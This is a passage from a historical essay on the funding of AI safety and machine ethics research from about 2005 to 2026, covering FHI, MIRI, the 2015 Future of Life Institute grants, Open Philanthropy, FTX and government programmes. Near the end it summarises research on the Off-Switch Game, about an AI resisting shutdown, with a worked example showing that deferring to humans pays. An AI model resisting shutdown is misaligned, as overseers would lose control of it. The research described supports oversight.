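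Sandberg's own explanation is that the subject turned out to be deeper than Bostrom had expected, while enhancement began to look minor by comparison. This explanation fits the dates best. It is also the most flattering to FHI, because it attributes the decision to purely intellectual reasons.

Funding mattered more in the next stage, because it determined who could join Bostrom. Alexander Tamas, a technology investor, paid for Dewey's fellowship. The Martin School's second round of funding paid Bostrom's salary. It was for studying long-range technological change, which was broad enough to include a book on superintelligent machines.

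### Who could choose their own work in 2014

A better test of Bostrom's remark is to compare people at FHI who had different funders at the same time. In April 2014 Nick Beckstead, a research fellow there, interviewed its manager, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, about its finances. Beckstead warned readers that he might be inclined to ask his own employer easy questions. By then FHI had a budget of about £700,000 and 12 staff. According to *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014* (Beckstead, 2014), Bostrom and Dewey could work almost entirely on what they thought most important. The other researchers could largely do so, but institutional funders placed "fairly substantial constraints" on them.

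This supports a milder version of the remark. Restricted money did influence what people worked on, but they still spent most of their time on things they valued. Restrictions also came from private funders as well as public bodies. More than 80% of the budget came from two large projects with "industry and academic funders", almost certainly Amlin and the Martin School. Amlin wanted to know whether insurers endangered themselves by all using the same catastrophe models. Sandberg calls the work useful but "not a natural fit", and FHI later passed it on to another institute. So a private company had also drawn FHI away from its main interests. The academic funder's money came from James Martin's private fortune.

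FHI was also much less financially secure than MIRI. Its reserves of about £100,000 would have covered seven weeks of spending, and it had recently used some of them to pay two researchers who were between grants. It once had four excellent applicants but could afford to hire only one. Ó hÉigeartaigh said that with another £600,000 he would, among other things, move some researchers off restrictive grants so that they could choose more of their own work.

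With even less private money, the new Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge struggled to start its research. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn founded it in 2012, and Tallinn gave £60,000 to get it started. It then applied for a large grant from the European Research Council, which came close to approving the proposal but turned it down. Beckstead reports that in April 2014 the centre's founders were advising policymakers and giving lectures, but its research programmes had not begun. FHI had just won a grant from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, but for a different subject, population ethics, which is the philosophy of how to value the number and welfare of future people.

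### The end of FHI

FHI grew quickly after *Superintelligence* and reached about 40 staff, but it was still part of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which controlled its hiring. In 2020 the faculty stopped it from recruiting and raising money, and its staff gradually left. In late 2023 the faculty announced it would not renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

Former staff blame bureaucracy. By their count, getting one small grant into FHI's account took 308 emails after both the funder and the university had approved it. But some also blame FHI. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative", and Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, complained in his 2021 resignation letter that Bostrom had put his own research before relations with the university. At FHI's request, its largest donor, Open Philanthropy,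 asked the university to give the institute more autonomy. Staff told Ough that Oxford reacted badly. The university has never explained its reasons in detail.

FHI was short of money for its first ten years and adjusted its research to suit its funders. In its last years, it could not spend a large part of its biggest grant because the faculty limited its hiring.

### MIRI and FHI beside the Navy's award

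AI Impacts estimates that MIRI and FHI, which made up almost the whole field of AI risk research, together spent about $1.75 million on AI safety in 2014. The Navy's award for a single machine ethics project, on moral competence in robots, averaged nearly as much, at $1.5 million a year.

The two figures measure different things, because the first is an estimate of one year's spending and the second is a fifth of the Navy's expected maximum.

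The estimate for MIRI and FHI also leaves out some of their spending, because AI Impacts counted only their work on AI safety. MIRI spent about $950,000 that year and FHI's budget was nearly $1.2 million, for a total of $2.1 million. If AI Impacts counted all of MIRI's spending, it counted a little over two-thirds of FHI's budget.

AI Impacts included only people who saw themselves as working on AI safety, which left out computer scientists who studied how to check and control AI systems for other reasons. The Navy's figure leaves out every other machine ethics project, such as Verifiable Autonomy in Britain. If those projects are counted, machine ethics may well have had more money than AI risk research in 2014.

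The groups also had different costs to cover. Universities already paid the professors on the Navy project for most of the year, so most of the award could go to students, junior researchers and university overheads. MIRI had to pay its researchers' whole salaries out of donations. A researcher at FHI cost about £55,000 a year including office rent and bare essentials, or £77,000 including travel, conferences and a share of the administration as well. The university charged public research councils considerably more for the same researcher, but usually waived the extra charge for philanthropists.

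The difference in scale is clearer over several years, since a single year's spending can be unusual. MIRI spent about $4.6 million in the five years from 2010 to 2014. The Navy offered $7.5 million over five years, enough to fund MIRI for about eight years at its average rate of spending. All the income that Sandberg lists for FHI from 2005 to 2016 was worth roughly $7 million.

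## What changed when Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy began to give?

In January 2015 Elon Musk promised $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, nearly six times what MIRI and FHI together had spent on AI safety the year before. The institute was a new Boston non-profit run almost entirely by volunteers. Its president was the physicist Max Tegmark, and its founders included Jaan Tallinn, a MIRI donor.

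Tallinn had also paid for the conference that led to the gift, where 79 people met in Puerto Rico at the start of the month to discuss the risks of advanced AI. The institute then published an open letter calling for research on how to keep AI "robust and beneficial". DeepMind's founders and leading AI researchers at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft signed it. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* quotes Musk's reason for giving: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". Musk cited the opinion of established scientists, whereas many of MIRI's donors had come to the subject through Yudkowsky's writing.

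CSER (2015), the Cambridge centre that Tallinn helped found and Musk advised, announced that most of the money would go to technical AI research.

### An open competition

Earlier donors had mostly chosen an organisation and let it decide what to do. The Future of Life Institute instead invited researchers at any university or non-profit to compete for about $6 million of Musk's money. Its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) describes grants of roughly $100,000 to $500,000 for small teams to run projects of up to three years, and a larger grant of up to $1.5 million to set up a research centre on AI policy and forecasting.

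Applicants first sent a summary of 300 to 500 words (up to 1,000 for a centre), a rough budget and a CV. A panel screened these and invited the best applicants to write a full proposal of up to 15 pages, or 20 for a centre. Outside specialists reviewed the full proposals in confidence, and a panel of scientists ranked them. The first deadline was 1 March, and the institute announced the winners on 1 July.

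Reviewers had to estimate each proposal's "expected positive impact per dollar". A project with a small chance of success could qualify if its result would be important enough. The institute excluded research that only made AI more capable, and gave priority to work that would still be useful if machines became far more powerful than they were in 2015. It wanted to fund research too speculative or long-term for the usual funders, and expected that good candidates for its grants would generally be poorly suited to the NSF or DARPA.

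The procedure was much like the NSF's. One difference was overhead, the part of a grant that a university keeps for its buildings and administration. The institute allowed at most 15%, far less than American universities normally charge federal agencies, and some applicants didn't know whether they were supposed to negotiate the rate with their employers.

### Thirty-seven winners

About 300 applicants asked for a total of $105 million, and 37 of them won, or roughly one in eight. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) lists every award:

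| Size of award | Number | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Under $100,000 | 12 | $0.8 million |
| $100,000 to $199,999 | 11 | $1.4 million |
| $200,000 to $343,000 | 13 | $3.0 million |
| $1.5 million | 1 | $1.5 million |
| All awards | 37 | $6.7 million |

The Future of Life Institute gave the total as $7.1 million in the same report, but its later page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives $6.5 million. The median award was $125,000, slightly more than the Andersons' first NSF grant.

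The $1.5 million went to Nick Bostrom for a research centre that FHI would share with CSER, whose research programme had stalled for lack of money. That was more than a fifth of everything the institute awarded. The largest project grant, $342,727, went to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, for work on machines that learn what people value. MIRI received $250,000 for its own research on the same broad problem and $49,310 for AI Impacts, a forecasting project it hosted. The smallest award was $20,000.

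Most of the winners had never worked for MIRI or FHI. One was Thomas Dietterich, then president of the main American AI society, who wanted machines to notice situations their designers had not foreseen. Another was Manuela Veloso, a former president of the society, who wanted robots to explain their decisions. A few of the winners were machine ethicists.

### What Open Philanthropy bought with $1.2 million

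Musk's $6 million had to be paid out evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. Because every winner started at the same time, the institute could spend the full amount only if every project lasted three years. If some projects ended after one or two years, there would be no newer ones to use the remaining money.

Open Philanthropy, which was following the competition as a possible contributor, concluded that good proposals would go unfunded and added $1,186,000, about a sixth of the money available. The grant paid for shorter projects. Open Philanthropy's program officer Howie Lempel also rearranged the budgets of about ten winners to fit Musk's condition. In its April 2017 review of the competition, Open Philanthropy said that about eight of the 37 projects would not have been funded without its grant, though the institute might have funded some of them by cutting the others' budgets.

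The foundation had hoped that offering money would get it a say in the selection, and it did. Dario Amodei, an AI researcher who advised it, joined the review panel and argued for 11 of the first-round proposals. Ten of them went through to the second round, probably because of him. Four won grants, but the panel rejected at least four others.

In its account of the grant, Open Philanthropy was pleased with the winners but criticized parts of the process. The institute was asking the foundation for money while helping it judge the proposals, so it had a reason to make them look good. It had reported more very strong first-round proposals than the foundation's staff could find. It had also told finalists that requests under $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Several applicants considered withdrawing because the money hardly justified the effort, and some strong proposals from leading universities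 dropped out between the rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected that this was one reason why few winners worked on deep learning, the neural-network method behind most of the later progress in AI.

By the time of the 2017 review, the winners had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and organised or joined 87 workshops. Open Philanthropy believed it had made eight of the projects possible, and six of those had gone fairly well. But many of the three-year projects cost only about $60,000 a year, less than the foundation would have expected to pay for one graduate student. Open Philanthropy had also grown more worried that some researchers would relabel their existing work as AI safety without changing it.

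### Why a foundation chose AI risk

Open Philanthropy's money came mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. The organization grew out of a partnership between the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, and the charity evaluator GiveWell. Its approach drew on effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Staff compared causes by how much was at stake, how few people were working on them and how much a donor could achieve.

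In March 2015 Open Philanthropy made AI one of its priorities among global catastrophic risks. It thought machines might match people at a wide range of mental tasks within the century, and that misuse or an accident could then cause a catastrophe. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* adds that progress might be surprisingly fast and leave society unprepared. It suggests that a donor could fund technical research, work on law, ethics and policy, or education. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, estimated at least a 10% chance that within 20 years AI would transform the world on the scale of the industrial revolution.

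The case for giving needs only a small chance of disaster, if the disaster would be bad enough and hardly anyone is trying to prevent it. Its weak point is the third criterion, how much a donor could achieve. Open Philanthropy admitted that the research from the competition might prove useless, and considered this a risk of the whole field. It justified the grant partly by the hope of interesting more researchers in the subject.

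Open Philanthropy then began to choose recipients itself. Daniel Dewey, the former FHI fellow who had helped to run the 2015 competition, became its program officer for AI. In August 2016 the foundation gave the University of California, Berkeley, $5,555,550 over five years for a new Center for Human-Compatible AI under Stuart Russell. This was 16 times the grant Russell had won in the competition. At $1.1 million a year, it was also the first grant in the field to come close to the Navy's award for moral competence in robots. In 2018 the foundation also started to support individual doctoral students, and gave them wide freedom to decide which research would be most valuable.

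### MIRI's shrinking share

The new donors quickly changed which organisations made up the field. Seb Farquhar, whose estimates AI Impacts republished in February 2017, put spending on AI safety at $1.75 million in 2014, $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016. Behind the totals are these amounts, in millions of dollars:

| | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.75 |
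| FHI, with the centre it shared with CSER | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.20 |
| Companies | 0 | 0.70 | 1.60 |
| Other universities and non-profits | 0 | 0 | 2.01 |
| Total | 1.75 | 3.28 | 6.56 |
| MIRI's share | 54% | 50% | 27% |

MIRI's budget nearly doubled over 2015 and 2016, but its share of the total fell by half. Its budget grew along with the field in 2015, then barely changed in 2016, while the winners of the competition started work and companies more than doubled their spending. By the end of 2016, more than 50 organisations had programmes on AI safety, up from essentially two at the end of 2014.

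As in his figure for 2014, Farquhar counted only work that was explicitly about AI safety, and he also left out near-term AI policy. If an organisation did other things, he estimated the relevant part from its list of projects. He tried to count money in the year the work was done, whatever the date of the grant.

He had no budgets for the companies, so he asked researchers how much of their time they and their colleagues spent on safety. He assumed that a full-time researcher cost $300,000 a year, including computing and overheads. His estimate of $1 million for DeepMind in 2016 therefore amounts to just over three full-time researchers. OpenAI and Google's research group Google Brain had at most one or two each.

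This method probably exaggerates how far MIRI fell behind. In Farquhar's figures, a researcher who left a poorly paid non-profit post for OpenAI could cost about ten times as much for the same work. MIRI had seven research fellows at the end of 2016 and was still the largest technical group.

The jump in 2016 also depends on when the grants are counted. Farquhar assumed that the competition's winners spent nothing in 2015, 37% of their money in 2016 and most of the rest later, because universities are slow to process grants. But the Future of Life Institute paid the winners about $2.6 million in 2015. If grants were counted when they were paid, spending in 2015 would have been close to $6 million, and most of the growth would have come a year earlier.

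Within two years, private donors had moved much of the field into universities. They had less to do with its growth inside companies, though Campos and Schiff report that Yudkowsky had introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, who became the company's first investor.

### Thirty million dollars for OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced its largest grant in the field yet, $30 million to OpenAI over three years. That was about $10 million a year, almost as much as Farquhar had just forecast for the whole field in 2017. *Timeline of AI safety* records a grant of $3.75 million to MIRI in the same year, an eighth of the OpenAI grant.

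OpenAI was then a non-profit, but it aimed to build highly capable AI, and it could spend the grant on any of its work. Safety was a small part of that work. Farquhar put OpenAI's spending on safety research at $450,000 for 2016. Open Philanthropy expected the main benefit to come from a partnership with OpenAI, and did not claim that its money would mostly pay for safety. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement.

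Some critics thought Open Philanthropy was helping to create the danger it wanted to prevent, because another well-funded laboratory might speed up progress and force its competitors to hurry. Defenders answered that OpenAI would build the technology anyway, so it was better to have someone on its board who cared about the risks.

In 2017 the blogger Benjamin Hoffman raised another objection. He argued that OpenAI must have wanted Open Philanthropy's endorsement more than its $30 million, which was only 3% of the $1 billion that backers had pledged to OpenAI in 2015. He thought such a rich organisation would not give away a board seat for so little.

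OpenAI turned out to have much less money than that. It later put its total donations at about $130 million, roughly an eighth of the pledge. Musk has said that he gave about $100 million, but OpenAI puts the figure below $45 million. If the $130 million includes Open Philanthropy's grant, as it presumably does, the foundation supplied nearly a quarter of all the donations. OpenAI therefore had good reason to want the money, which makes Hoffman's argument much weaker, although he could not have known this in 2017. The grant also made more difference to OpenAI's growth than 3% suggests, which strengthens the worry about speeding up AI.

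Open Philanthropy disclosed a conflict of interest. Karnofsky shared a house with two OpenAI researchers who advised the foundation, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Amodei had helped select the winners of the 2015 competition, who included Christiano. So few people worked on AI risk that a donor who wanted expert advice could hardly avoid asking potential recipients or their friends. The Navy had a similar problem when Paul Bello wrote a call for proposals in a field where he knew many of the researchers.

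What the board seat achieved is hard to tell because boards meet in private. Karnofsky was a director when OpenAI set up a for-profit company in 2019 and took $1 billion from Microsoft, as much as all the original pledges combined. He left in 2021, after the Amodeis and several colleagues had quit OpenAI to found a rival, Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year. In November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They had the legal power to remove him, but by then they could not keep him out against the opposition of employees and investors. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Altman was back within five days, and Toner lost her seat.

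### The FTX Future Fund

In February 2022, Sam Bankman-Fried launched the FTX Future Fund, which for a few months seemed likely to rival Open Philanthropy. Bankman-Fried supported effective altruism and had made a fortune from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. His fund planned to give away at least $100 million that year, and possibly as much as $1 billion, for AI safety and other work on humanity's long-term future.

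By the end of June the new fund had committed about $132 million across all its causes. Between February and August it granted roughly $32 million for AI safety, which was nearly five times Farquhar's figure for the entire field in 2016 but only about 3% of the largest sum the fund had talked about.

FTX ran out of money in November and filed for bankruptcy on the 11th. The fund's staff had resigned the day before, warning that the fund would probably not be able to pay many of the grants it had promised. Researchers who had hired people or left jobs because they had been promised grants had to find the money elsewhere.

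Recipients could also lose grants that had already been paid, because a bankrupt company's administrators can try to recover money that it gave away shortly before it failed. Many recipients had to return what they had received after about 11 August. Effective Ventures, the parent charity of several effective altruist organisations, agreed to return $26.8 million. The Andersons' NSF grants were small, but they never carried this risk because they did not depend on one person's business.

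FTX had also bought shares in Anthropic for about $500 million, over three times what the Future Fund had committed by June. The administrators sold them in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, and the money went to FTX's creditors.

### Dependence on one funder

The collapse left the field even more dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna. In 2024, the main funders gave about $111 million in grants for AI safety. Open Philanthropy gave $64 million of this, or 57%, and the next largest funder, Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund, gave $13 million.

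Other counts are much higher. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimates that philanthropists gave $9 billion to $15 billion to fight climate change in 2023, about 20 times what they gave to AI safety and security in 2024. This implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety and security. The counts probably differ mostly because they include different kinds of work. The lower count covers known funders and concentrates on reducing extreme risks, while "safety and security" can also include a good deal of policy work, cybersecurity and protection against biological weapons.

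Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, as it took on more work for donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna. It already advised more than 20 people who were giving significant amounts to AI safety. It offers them lists of suitable recipients, helps them assess proposals and introduces them to experts.

Open Philanthropy wants other funders for practical reasons. Good Ventures turns down some proposals that the staff consider excellent, and conservative groups working on AI policy may not suit it. Such groups also have more influence with politicians on their own side if their donors are recognisably conservative, just as a group working on European policy benefits from European donors. A second funder might also correct the staff's mistakes. They concede that they were slow to see how useful technical safety research had become as AI improved, and were glad that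 a smaller fund had already been paying for some of it. In 2025 they tried to catch up by holding a $40 million competition for technical research, more than six times the size of the one that Musk's money had been meant to finance ten years earlier.

Many recipients want less than half of their income to come from any one source. If an organisation keeps to an even split, each dollar from someone else lets it accept another dollar from Good Ventures, which Coefficient Giving calls an implicit match. For these reasons, Coefficient Giving believes it can usually offer outside donors grants that do two to five times as much good per dollar as the last grants Good Ventures makes. It is recruiting donors when it makes this claim, and nobody can measure the benefits it is comparing.

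Governments have also begun to pay for alignment research. The British-led Alignment Project has raised £27 million since July 2025, according to the AI Security Institute, though part of that comes from companies and philanthropists.

### Money from AI companies' shareholders

The next large donors may be people who own shares in AI companies. Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and that employees had promised to donate shares worth billions of dollars, which the company would match. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion the following month. At that price, a thousandth of the company was worth $380 million, more than the $330 million Open Philanthropy had spent on AI risk up to 2023.

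OpenAI's original non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has become a potential funder too. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the foundation kept a stake of about 26% in the company, then worth around $130 billion. It said it would spend $25 billion on health and on making society more resilient to AI, but set no fixed timetable.

Even a small part of these sums could replace Coefficient Giving as the field's main source of money. But they are pledges and share values, like OpenAI's first billion and Bankman-Fried's fortune, and most of the money is for charity in general. The donors would also be richer if AI companies did well, which could make it awkward for them to fund research that argues for slowing those companies down. This is already true of the older funders to some extent, since Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021 and Moskovitz took part.

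## Did either field draw on the other's funders?

Elon Musk funded a 2015 competition meant to reduce the risks of advanced AI. Some of the winners worked on machine ethics, including two teams that wanted machines to make moral decisions and Wendell Wallach, one of the field's founders.

| Recipient | Award | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Francesca Rossi, University of Padova | $275,000 | Ethical principles for decisions that people and machines make together |
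| Vincent Conitzer and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, Duke University | $200,000 | An AI system that makes plausible moral judgements |
| Wendell Wallach, Yale University | $180,000 | Workshops on controlling autonomous machines |

The awards total $655,000, about a tenth of what the Future of Life Institute gave out that year and three and a half times the Andersons' first two NSF grants. Spread over three years, they come to about $220,000 a year, while the Navy was spending nearly seven times that amount annually on moral competence in robots.

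### Ethical limits on a group decision

Rossi, a computer scientist, was president of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence when she won her award. *AI Researcher Francesca Rossi* (Kumar, 2016) mentions the award. She expected people to share decisions with driverless cars, companion robots and diagnostic systems, and thought they would trust machines more if the machines behaved as ethically as people.

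Computer scientists already had methods for combining a group's preferences into one decision, as an election does. Rossi wanted to add moral limits. Suppose two doctors and a diagnostic program rank four treatments, and the most popular one requires deceiving the patient. A simple vote would choose it. Under Rossi's plan, the system would also check the options against basic ethical "laws" and further rules with different priorities. It would have a procedure for resolving conflicts between them, and when the outcome was uncertain, it would keep the risk of breaking a law below a set limit.

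*Safety Constraints and Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Making Systems* (Rossi, 2017) lists among its partners the Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene and the philosopher John Tasioulas of King's College London. The Navy had paid Tufts and its partners for the same mixture of computing, psychology and philosophy.

Rossi told the Future of Life Institute that its programme filled a gap in international funding because it combined safe AI with work across disciplines. Grant winners tend to praise their funders, but she knew the public alternatives well. The gap later narrowed when an NSF award, listed by Grantome, supported research on group decisions in which moral values may conflict with people's preferences. The project's page, *Modeling and Learning Ethical Principles for Embedding into Group Decision Support Systems*, describes much the same aim as Rossi's, but it is unclear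 whether her grant led to the later one.

### Predicting moral judgements at Duke

Conitzer, a computer scientist, and Sinnott-Armstrong, a philosopher, thought AI systems put too much weight on the consequences of actions and left out things that matter to people, such as rights, promises, motives and family roles. The team planned to find out which features affect people's moral judgements and then build those features into a program.

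The Duke team's first program predicted moral judgements with the methods online shops use to recommend products. A shop can predict what a customer will think of a film from the ratings of customers with similar tastes. The team applied this method to an existing set of ratings, from 1 to 5, of how wrong various actions are. According to Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Vincent Conitzer*, the best version predicted 55% of the ratings correctly, compared with 20% for random guessing. A program that always gives the most common rating would be a fairer comparison, and it could score well above 20%.

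The team also asked people when they would let a computer make a morally important decision, such as guiding a military drone or allocating a donated kidney. Their answers depended mainly on how capable they thought computers and people were, and less on concerns about fairness or harm. Most people preferred a computer for familiar tasks such as setting a car's distance from the one ahead.

A third part of the project dealt with game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice. In the "trust game", one player can send money to another, the money grows on the way, and the second player decides how much to return. A purely selfish second player returns nothing, so a first player who expects this sends nothing. Real people often do better, presumably because they think betraying trust is wrong. The team worked out an alternative solution for ethical players and a method for computing it.

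Conitzer saw a danger in copying people's judgements. A program trained on the judgements of a century ago would have learned racism and sexism, and one trained today might preserve attitudes to animals that later generations will condemn. The Andersons had reduced this problem by relying on ethicists, but this limited them to questions on which the ethicists agreed.

He did not think AI was about to wipe out humanity, or would be able to for a long time, and his team was not trying to prevent it. The institute had therefore paid for machine ethics in its own right. In its proposal, though, the team did connect the two subjects, suggesting that the work might help highly advanced systems act ethically and so be more "robust and beneficial", the phrase from the institute's open letter.

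### OpenAI's million dollars

Other private funders followed. In 2018 the Templeton World Charity Foundation gave Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and their colleague Jana Schaich Borg $205,147 to study how AI could improve human moral judgement, according to Duke University's *Moral Artificial Intelligence*. The next funder was an AI company, OpenAI, which gave $1 million for a project led by Sinnott-Armstrong and Schaich Borg to predict people's moral judgements when relevant considerations conflict in medicine, law or business, according to eWeek.

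The Andersons had attempted something similar with MedEthEx, but this project had a company as its sponsor and more than five times the money of their first two grants. OpenAI may have had a practical interest in the results, since people ask its chatbots for advice on all three subjects.

Accounts of the grant differ. Duke University's *Making Moral AI* lists the funder as OpenAI LP, the company's for-profit arm, and the dates as July 2022 to June 2026. But heise online's *Predicting moral decisions* attributes the money to OpenAI's non-profit and describes a three-year professorship ending in 2025. Duke's entry is more reliable on the dates and the type of award, which it lists as a research grant. Sinnott-Armstrong reportedly said he was not allowed to discuss the work. The public therefore knows less about this $1 million than about the $110,631 the NSF gave the Andersons, whose promises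 are in the public award record.

Conitzer's later funding was closer to AI risk research. He received $3 million from the Center for Emerging Risk Research in Switzerland and $500,000 from the Cooperative AI Foundation for his laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, which studies how AI systems can cooperate with each other and with people. Together, these amounts are more than 17 times his team's award from the Future of Life Institute.

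### Critics, conveners and a code of ethics

With Wallach's award, the Hastings Center, a bioethics research institute, planned three workshops to bring together experts from the many fields that were trying to make autonomous systems safe and sensitive to human values. According to the project summary from the Future of Life Institute, these experts often did not know of each other's work, so they missed chances to collaborate and repeated research others had already done. The workshops were to produce a joint research plan, a special report and two public symposia.

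Several other winners worked near the border between the fields. Daniel Weld wanted to give planning programs a set of social norms that they would never knowingly violate, because the programs could already find creative ways to reach a goal but could not distinguish harmful side effects from harmless ones. This is machine ethics in the narrow sense, and it resembles the rule Briggs and Scheutz gave their robot against actions that might hurt someone.

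Peter Asaro, who had criticised Ronald Arkin's ethical governor, received money to study who should be liable when an autonomous system causes harm. Heather Roff's project on how people can keep "meaningful human control" over weapons included a public database of existing, partly autonomous weapons. At the University of Oxford, the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge worked with Peter Millican and Paula Boddington on a code of ethics for AI researchers. These three projects concern the duties of people, so they are closer to Veruggio's roboethics than to the Andersons' work.

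The overlap slightly inflates the early figures for AI safety because AI Impacts counted the competition's winners as part of the field. The awards to Rossi, Wallach and the Duke team account for about $240,000 of the $6.56 million spent in 2016, based on AI Impacts' assumptions about when the winners spent their money.

### Value alignment as computer science

Stuart Russell's award from the same competition was for research on machines that learn what people want. His group at Berkeley turned this into a mathematical problem that computer scientists could study without having any view on human extinction.

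In their 2016 paper, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define value alignment as a game between a human and a robot. Ordinary "inverse reinforcement learning" infers a person's goals by watching what the person does. In the Berkeley version, the human and the robot receive the same reward, but at first only the human knows what earns it. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) writes the reward as

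r(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

Here s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the actions of the human and the robot, and θ is the human's objective. The robot starts with a range of possible objectives and narrows them down as it watches the human act.

The human and robot can do better if the human teaches. A cook working alone takes the quickest route to a finished meal, but a cook with a robot helper may do something slower that makes the aim obvious. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that acting as if alone is not always the best strategy in this game. At first, the calculations were practical only for very small problems, because the number of options to consider grew exponentially with the number of possible objectives. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed this obstacle by using the fact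 that the human already knows the objective. In the paper's larger problems, the human did teach, and the robot interpreted the actions as teaching.

A related paper, *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), applies the same uncertainty to a classic worry in AI risk research, that a machine might stop people from switching it off. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide. Suppose it estimates a 60% chance that its plan is worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −10, while being switched off is worth 0.

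- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, if the person always decides correctly.

The robot does best by leaving the switch alone, provided the person is fairly rational and the robot is unsure whether its plan is good. If the person decided wrongly 40% of the time, waiting would be worth only 2, the same as acting at once. A robot certain that its plan was good would gain nothing by asking.

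### Public money that nobody counted

Despite the Future of Life Institute's expectations of its applicants, Russell's problem might have suited the NSF or DARPA. Work on it used standard tools from robotics and decision theory, and a reviewer could judge the proofs without accepting the argument about superhuman machines.

Russell's large private grants do not show who paid for each of his group's papers, because a university laboratory often combines several grants and doctoral students may bring their own fellowships. The paper on cooperative learning appeared in June 2016, two months before Open Philanthropy announced its $5.6 million grant for Russell's new centre, so that grant did not start the research.

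The AI Impacts estimates don't settle the question either, because they leave out mainstream computer science. Another winner of the 2015 competition, André Platzer, had already built a program for proving that machines such as cars and aircraft behave safely. It had helped to analyse ACAS X, a system that prevents aircraft collisions. Platzer's work counted as AI safety only once the Future of Life Institute paid him to extend it to machines that use AI, regardless of who had funded it before.

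The contrast between public and private money is clearest for organisations such as MIRI, which depended on donations. It is less clear for university research, where the same theorem can count as robotics in one grant and AI alignment in another.

### A Navy-funded critique

At least one paper on value alignment came out of military funding. Tufts University's list of publications from the Navy's moral-competence project includes "Value alignment or misalignment – what will keep systems accountable?", which Thomas Arnold, Daniel Kasenberg and Matthias Scheutz presented at a 2017 workshop on AI, ethics and society. They criticised the idea that a machine could acquire human values by learning a reward from people's behaviour.

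The two groups disagreed because they described morality differently. The Berkeley group put everything the human cares about into one reward function. The Navy project started from norms, which people can state, discuss and use to hold each other to account. Whether an action breaks a norm often depends on what happened earlier. A robot that sees someone carry a drill out of a neighbour's garage can't tell whether the person is stealing it or collecting a borrowed tool unless it knows who owns the drill and what the neighbours agreed.

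A learned reward function could handle this case if the description of the world included the agreement, but somebody would have to know in advance that agreements matter. Accountability is harder. When a robot that follows explicit norms does something wrong, an investigator can look for the norm it broke or lacked. If the robot follows a learned reward, the investigator may find only a number that was too high.

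The Tufts group did not reject learning altogether. In 2018 Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz published a paper comparing norms and rewards as ways to train machines in ethics. Kasenberg also worked on inferring norms in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. By then the Navy was paying machine ethicists to work on a question that private donors had made prominent.

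The Duke team had also presented its work and joined a panel at an AAAI ethics workshop, and AAAI had hosted the Tufts paper too. So researchers from the two fields were beginning to meet at the same conferences, while most of their money still came from different sources.

### Governments start their own programmes

Governments began to fund AI safety under that name on a large scale in 2023. That year the NSF opened Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a $20 million programme for research on the safety of systems that use machine learning. Open Philanthropy supplied about $5 million of it, so about a quarter of the money in this public competition was private. In 2015 the foundation had similarly added money to Musk's competition.

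The British government went further, giving £100 million to the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models and studies their risks. The institute's Alignment Project has £27 million for research grants and draws on money from OpenAI and the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences as well as public funds. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which backs high-risk research, set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme that aims to give AI systems mathematical guarantees of safety. This aim resembles those of Platzer and the British project on verifiable autonomy.

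A 2026 dataset tries to add up what all the funders gave. It covers 323 events in AI safety from 2005 to June 2026, including 79 grants worth $763.6 million. The government entries are as follows:

| Programme or institute | Amount | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | $159.0 million | £100 million for the taskforce and £27 million for the Alignment Project |
| ARIA, Safeguarded AI | $74.0 million | Programme budget of £59 million |
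| Canadian AI Safety Institute | $36.5 million | C$50 million over five years |
| NSF, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $20.0 million | Whole programme, including Open Philanthropy's share |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | $19.7 million | A$29.9 million over four years |
| US AI Safety Institute | $10.0 million | Funding in 2024 |
| DARPA, GARD | $10.0 million | One financial year, 2024 |
| EU AI Office | $9.8 million | €9.08 million |
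| Total | $339.0 million | |

GARD was a programme to protect machine-learning systems from deceptive inputs, such as an image altered to fool a classifier.

### Did governments overtake the philanthropists?

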